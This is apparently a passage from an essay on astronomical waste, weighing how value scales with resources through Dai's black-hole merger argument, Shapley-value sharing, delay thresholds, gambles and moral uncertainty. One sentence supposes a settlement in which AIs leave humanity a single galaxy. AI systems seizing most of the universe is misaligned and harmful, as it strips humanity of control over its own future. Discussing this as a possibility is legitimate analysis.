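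Value might grow faster than resources up to some size. But suppose the mind that produces the most value per unit of matter is the size of a planet. A civilisation with twice as much matter would then build twice as many of those minds, so value would be proportional to resources from that point on. Value would keep growing faster than resources across the whole endowment only if the best mind were as large as the endowment. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the view that this growth continues very implausible.

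Someone might reply that one galaxy brain's experience is better than any number of human ones. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can represent this preference. If the universe can hold at most M units of any good, a human experience can count as 1 and a galaxy brain's experience as M + 1, so that no possible number of human experiences outweighs it. (Their weight of M² + 1 for a third good that outranks both is slightly too small. It should be (M + 1)².) These weights make the preference consistent but give no reason to hold it.

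### The physics of merging black holes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has given a different argument for increasing returns, based on how much entropy a black hole can absorb. A civilisation that erases bits has to put their entropy somewhere. In a note that Mike Stay quoted on a mathematics mailing list in 2015, Dai proposes pointing radiators at a black hole, because it is much colder than the sky. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 K.

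A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass. A joule of heat adds more entropy to a colder body, so a hole twice as heavy gains twice as much entropy per joule. Each kilogram a growing hole absorbs therefore adds more entropy than the one before, and its total entropy is proportional to the square of its mass.

A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 1.5 × 10^77 bits, so two kept apart have 3 × 10^77 bits. If they merge without losing any mass, the resulting hole has four times the entropy of one, or 6 × 10^77 bits, which is double the original total. In practice, two equal holes lose about 5% of their mass as gravitational waves when they merge, so the total entropy would increase by a factor closer to 1.8.

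If each operation is equally valuable and a black hole's entropy limits the number of operations, value grows as the square of the hole's mass. Twenty billion equal galaxies merged into one hole would allow 20 billion times as many erasures as the same galaxies in separate holes. The exponent k is therefore 2 when we measure the endowment by its matter, even though people value computation in proportion to its amount.

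The expansion of space prevents anyone from merging all the galaxies, but the squared law makes merging even some of them worthwhile. A civilisation that merged only 1% of the galaxies would get a ten-thousandth of the maximum, which is still 2 million times as much as all the galaxies would provide separately. The hole would be about half a million light-years in radius, so people living around it would wait over a million years for news from the other side. They could not avoid this delay by living far away, because shipping their waste to the hole could use more energy than its coldness saved.

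A more serious problem is that heat flows into black holes very slowly. Robin Hanson raised this objection in a December 1997 exchange of messages, though he agreed that black holes were by far the largest source of negentropy. Dai's reply in *Re: the ultimate refrigerator* calculates the flow from a shell around the hole. With a hole of a trillion solar masses, roughly the mass of the Milky Way, and a shell at 0.1 K, a civilisation could erase 6.5 × 10^44 bits a second. But erasing each bit would take as much energy as it would anywhere else at 0.1 K. To benefit from the hole's extreme cold, the shell has to be almost as cold as the hole. By Dai's formula, a shell at twice the hole's temperature could erase only about one bit every 30 years.

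Dai also noted that in an open universe, which expands for ever, a patient civilisation might do better to save its energy until the universe had cooled. In a universe with a cosmological constant, the horizon eventually reaches about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, far colder than this hole. Converting the same trillion solar masses into energy and releasing it as heat at that temperature would allow nearly 50 billion times as many erasures as the hole could absorb. The horizon's temperature doesn't depend on how much matter the civilisation has, so the number of erasures is again proportional to mass. Dai's squared law therefore matters for civilisations that can't wait for the universe to cool, but a giant hole absorbs heat so slowly that they would struggle to wait for that too.

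### Sharing the gains from a merger

If the squared law does hold and different people own the matter, they can get the most from it by putting it all into one hole, but then they have to agree on how to divide the result. Dai used this problem to introduce the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Under this rule, each owner's share is the amount they add when the owners join the project one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

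If Alice has 3 units of matter and Bob has 2, the merged hole yields 5² = 25. When Alice joins first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. When Bob joins first, he adds 4 and she adds 21. On average Alice gets 15 and Bob gets 10, which is in proportion to their matter. The same would hold for any number of owners.

Dai and other commenters worked out that the Shapley value gives proportional shares only when the yield is a combination of the mass and its square. If the yield grew as the cube, the total would be 125, and Alice would get 72 instead of her proportional 75. She could also cheat by registering half her matter in a friend's name, which would raise their combined share to 76.5.

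Hanson had described a future in which colonists race to claim resources and waste much of them along the way. Dai concluded from the squared law that there is less need for drastic policies to prevent such a race, because people have a strong reason to cooperate if merging makes everyone's matter more productive. This is a reasonable inference about people who want computation. It is less reassuring about someone who wants to become the single largest mind, because a share of a merged machine's output would not give that person sole control of it.

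Dai also acknowledged that the value people get from using negentropy, the yield to be divided, might not be proportional to the amount. If each owner's value grows as the square root of their negentropy, it is proportional to the matter they own, so someone who owned all the matter from the start would get only twice the value of someone who owned half.

### The effect on the case for delay

After a delay of T years, an endowment of size C has shrunk to C × e^(−λT). If its value is C^k, the value has shrunk by a factor of e^(−kλT). The loss rate in the rule for waiting therefore becomes kλ, and delay is worthwhile while

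p'/p > kλ.

For galaxies lost to the event horizon, λ is 1.8 × 10^-10. If value grows with the square of computation, the threshold rises to 3.6 × 10^-10. The table applies several choices of k to the earlier example, in which the chance of success starts at 80% and climbs slowly towards 90%. The last row assumes that value has a limit and is so close to it that losing 1% of the endowment reduces value by less than 0.001%.

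| How value grows with the endowment | Threshold per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| As the square (k = 2) | 3.6 × 10^-10 | 780 years |
| In proportion (k = 1) | 1.8 × 10^-10 | 820 years |
| As the square root (k = 0.5) | 0.9 × 10^-10 | 850 years |
| Close to an upper limit | 8 × 10^-14 | 1,200 years |

An immediate launch would be best in this example only if value grew as roughly the 14-millionth power of resources, and nobody holds a view like that. So on the total view, the case for delay hardly depends on whether returns increase or diminish.

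The threshold depends even less on k once we include other dangers. A catastrophe during the wait would destroy the whole future, whatever its size, so the full threshold is kλ + r, where r is the yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1%, k would have to exceed five million before the lost galaxies mattered as much as the risk of catastrophe. People alive now lose their whole share when they die, so k doesn't change their 0.75% threshold.

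A goal with a hard minimum need not be an exception. Suppose someone wants a mind that needs at least a certain number of galaxies and regards anything smaller as worthless. A year's delay could lose everything if it took the reachable total below that number. But if the number is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the present total, the chance that the total falls below it in the coming year is only λ.

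### Everything on a coin toss

The value of k matters much more when people have to choose between a large gamble and a smaller certainty. Suppose you can either take half the endowment for certain or toss a coin for all of it or nothing. If the whole endowment is worth 1, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and half the endowment is worth (1/2)^k, which is 0.71 if k is 0.5, 0.5 if k is 1, and 0.25 if k is 2. The table shows how likely winning must be for the gamble to be worth taking.

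| Value of k | Chance needed to give up half the endowment | Chance needed to give up one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1 in 141,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 20 billion |
| 2 | 25% | 1 in 4 × 10^20 |

The right-hand column could apply to a settlement with AIs that left humanity one secure galaxy. On every row, someone who trusted this arithmetic would turn down the settlement for a small chance of getting everything. Anyone who would accept the settlement must think that value has a limit, that it grows much more slowly than the square root, or that gambling with everyone's future is wrong however good the odds.

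Defining value through gambles can confuse a dislike of risk with a view about how good each future is. Someone might think that twice as many happy lives are exactly twice as good, yet refuse a fair coin toss for double or nothing because they dislike risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition would give this person a k below 1, even though they accept the proportional view.

The same numbers affect whether rivals should fight. Suppose two equally strong powers can divide the endowment or fight a war that one will win outright. If value is proportional to resources, a war that destroys anything is worse than dividing. If k is 2, each side should prefer war unless it would destroy more than 29% of the endowment. But with increasing returns, they would do better to merge their resources and share the value, as in Dai's bargain. Each would then be certain of half the value of the whole endowment,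 the same as the expected value of a war that destroyed nothing.

Dividing an endowment among more people therefore raises its total value when returns diminish, and merging shares raises it when returns increase. If 100 people share an endowment equally and each person's value grows as the kth power of their share, the total is 100^(1−k) times what one owner would get. Dividing the endowment multiplies the total by ten if k is 0.5 and cuts it to a hundredth if k is 2. This applies when value depends on what each person has, but if value depends only on how much humanity has altogether, ownership doesn't affect the total.

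### Not knowing which view is right

One approach is to average the views, weighted by how plausible each seems. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best possible future on the view without limits, and 0.8 on the two with an upper limit. The average is about 0.53, so by this method the person should give up this utopia only for a better than 53% chance of the best future.

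But this treats the best future as equally valuable on all three views. We could instead assume that the views agree about the value of common-sense utopia. The best future is then worth 10,000 utopias on the view without limits and 1.25 on each of the others, an average of about 3,300. With this change in the unit of measurement, a 0.03% chance of the best future would be enough, even though the person's credences are the same.

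Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method that gives 53%. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the weight of the unlimited view in familiar choices by a factor of more than a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. They think the better methods let views without limits count for more, but they don't draw a strong conclusion. This seems the right amount of confidence, since two defensible scales can give answers that differ by a factor of nearly 2,000.

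### Whether our universe is too small to matter

The proportional view also has the odd implication that the potential waste in our universe may be too small to care about, a possibility Dai raised in 2014. Krauss and Starkman's limit of 10^120 is very large, but a different universe might support vastly more computation, or an infinite amount.

Dai imagined a parliament inside one person's mind, where delegates for each moral view the person finds plausible bargain with one another. Suppose half the delegates represent the proportional view and half represent a view on which value has a limit. The person doesn't yet know whether their universe is small or 1,000 times larger, and thinks both equally likely. The proportional view's delegates care 1,000 times as much about the large universe, while the other delegates care equally about both.

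The delegates could make a deal in which the proportional view's delegate gives up all say in the small universe in return for three-quarters of the say in the large one. Weighted by how much each universe matters on the proportional view, that delegate's expected influence rises from about 250 to 375. The other delegate's average say rises from 50% to 62.5%. Both gain, but the proportional view's delegate has no say if the universe turns out to be the small one.

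Dai asked whether people who now know their universe is fairly small should act as if their moral views had already made such a deal. If so, they should largely stop caring about astronomical waste. Dai was unsure and admitted still caring about it. One reason for doubt is that no such deal took place, and a person can reasonably deny being bound by a promise that no part of them made. That reply will be less convincing to people who think rational agents should follow whatever policy they would have chosen before learning the facts.

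Wei Dai returned to the question in 2018 in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, which starts from the same deal but considers whether people here might influence much larger universes. If every mathematically possible universe exists, some with far more computing power than ours may be running simulations of our universe. Dai lists several ways that people in such a simulation might get out. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might release them out of kindness or for company. People in the simulation might also arrange a trade with agents they can't contact, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

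One reader explained why this wouldn't require us to believe that we are probably simulated. A faithful simulation of our universe contains people who make the same choices as we do. If their choices affect a much larger world, much of the value of our decisions could lie there. The argument still depends on a long chain of speculation, including that every possible universe exists and that some simulators leave a way out.

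Another commenter doubted that larger universes should dominate the calculation by orders of magnitude. Suppose you give 10% credence to a view on which a small universe matters as much as a large one. If you set the large universe's value at 1, the small one has an expected value of at least 0.1, so the large one can matter at most ten times as much. If you set the small universe's value at 1 instead, the large one could matter millions of times as much. The common-sense utopia example has the same problem with units. The commenter still thought that anyone who wants to prevent astronomical waste probably shouldn't care only about this universe.

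Neither of Dai's arguments strengthens the case for hurrying. If people should care less about our universe's resources, the value of safety and the loss from delay shrink by the same proportion, so the best length of time to wait stays the same. If much of the value lies in influencing larger universes, losing a galaxy in ours probably removes an even smaller share of that value, but extinction could still end any chance of influencing them.
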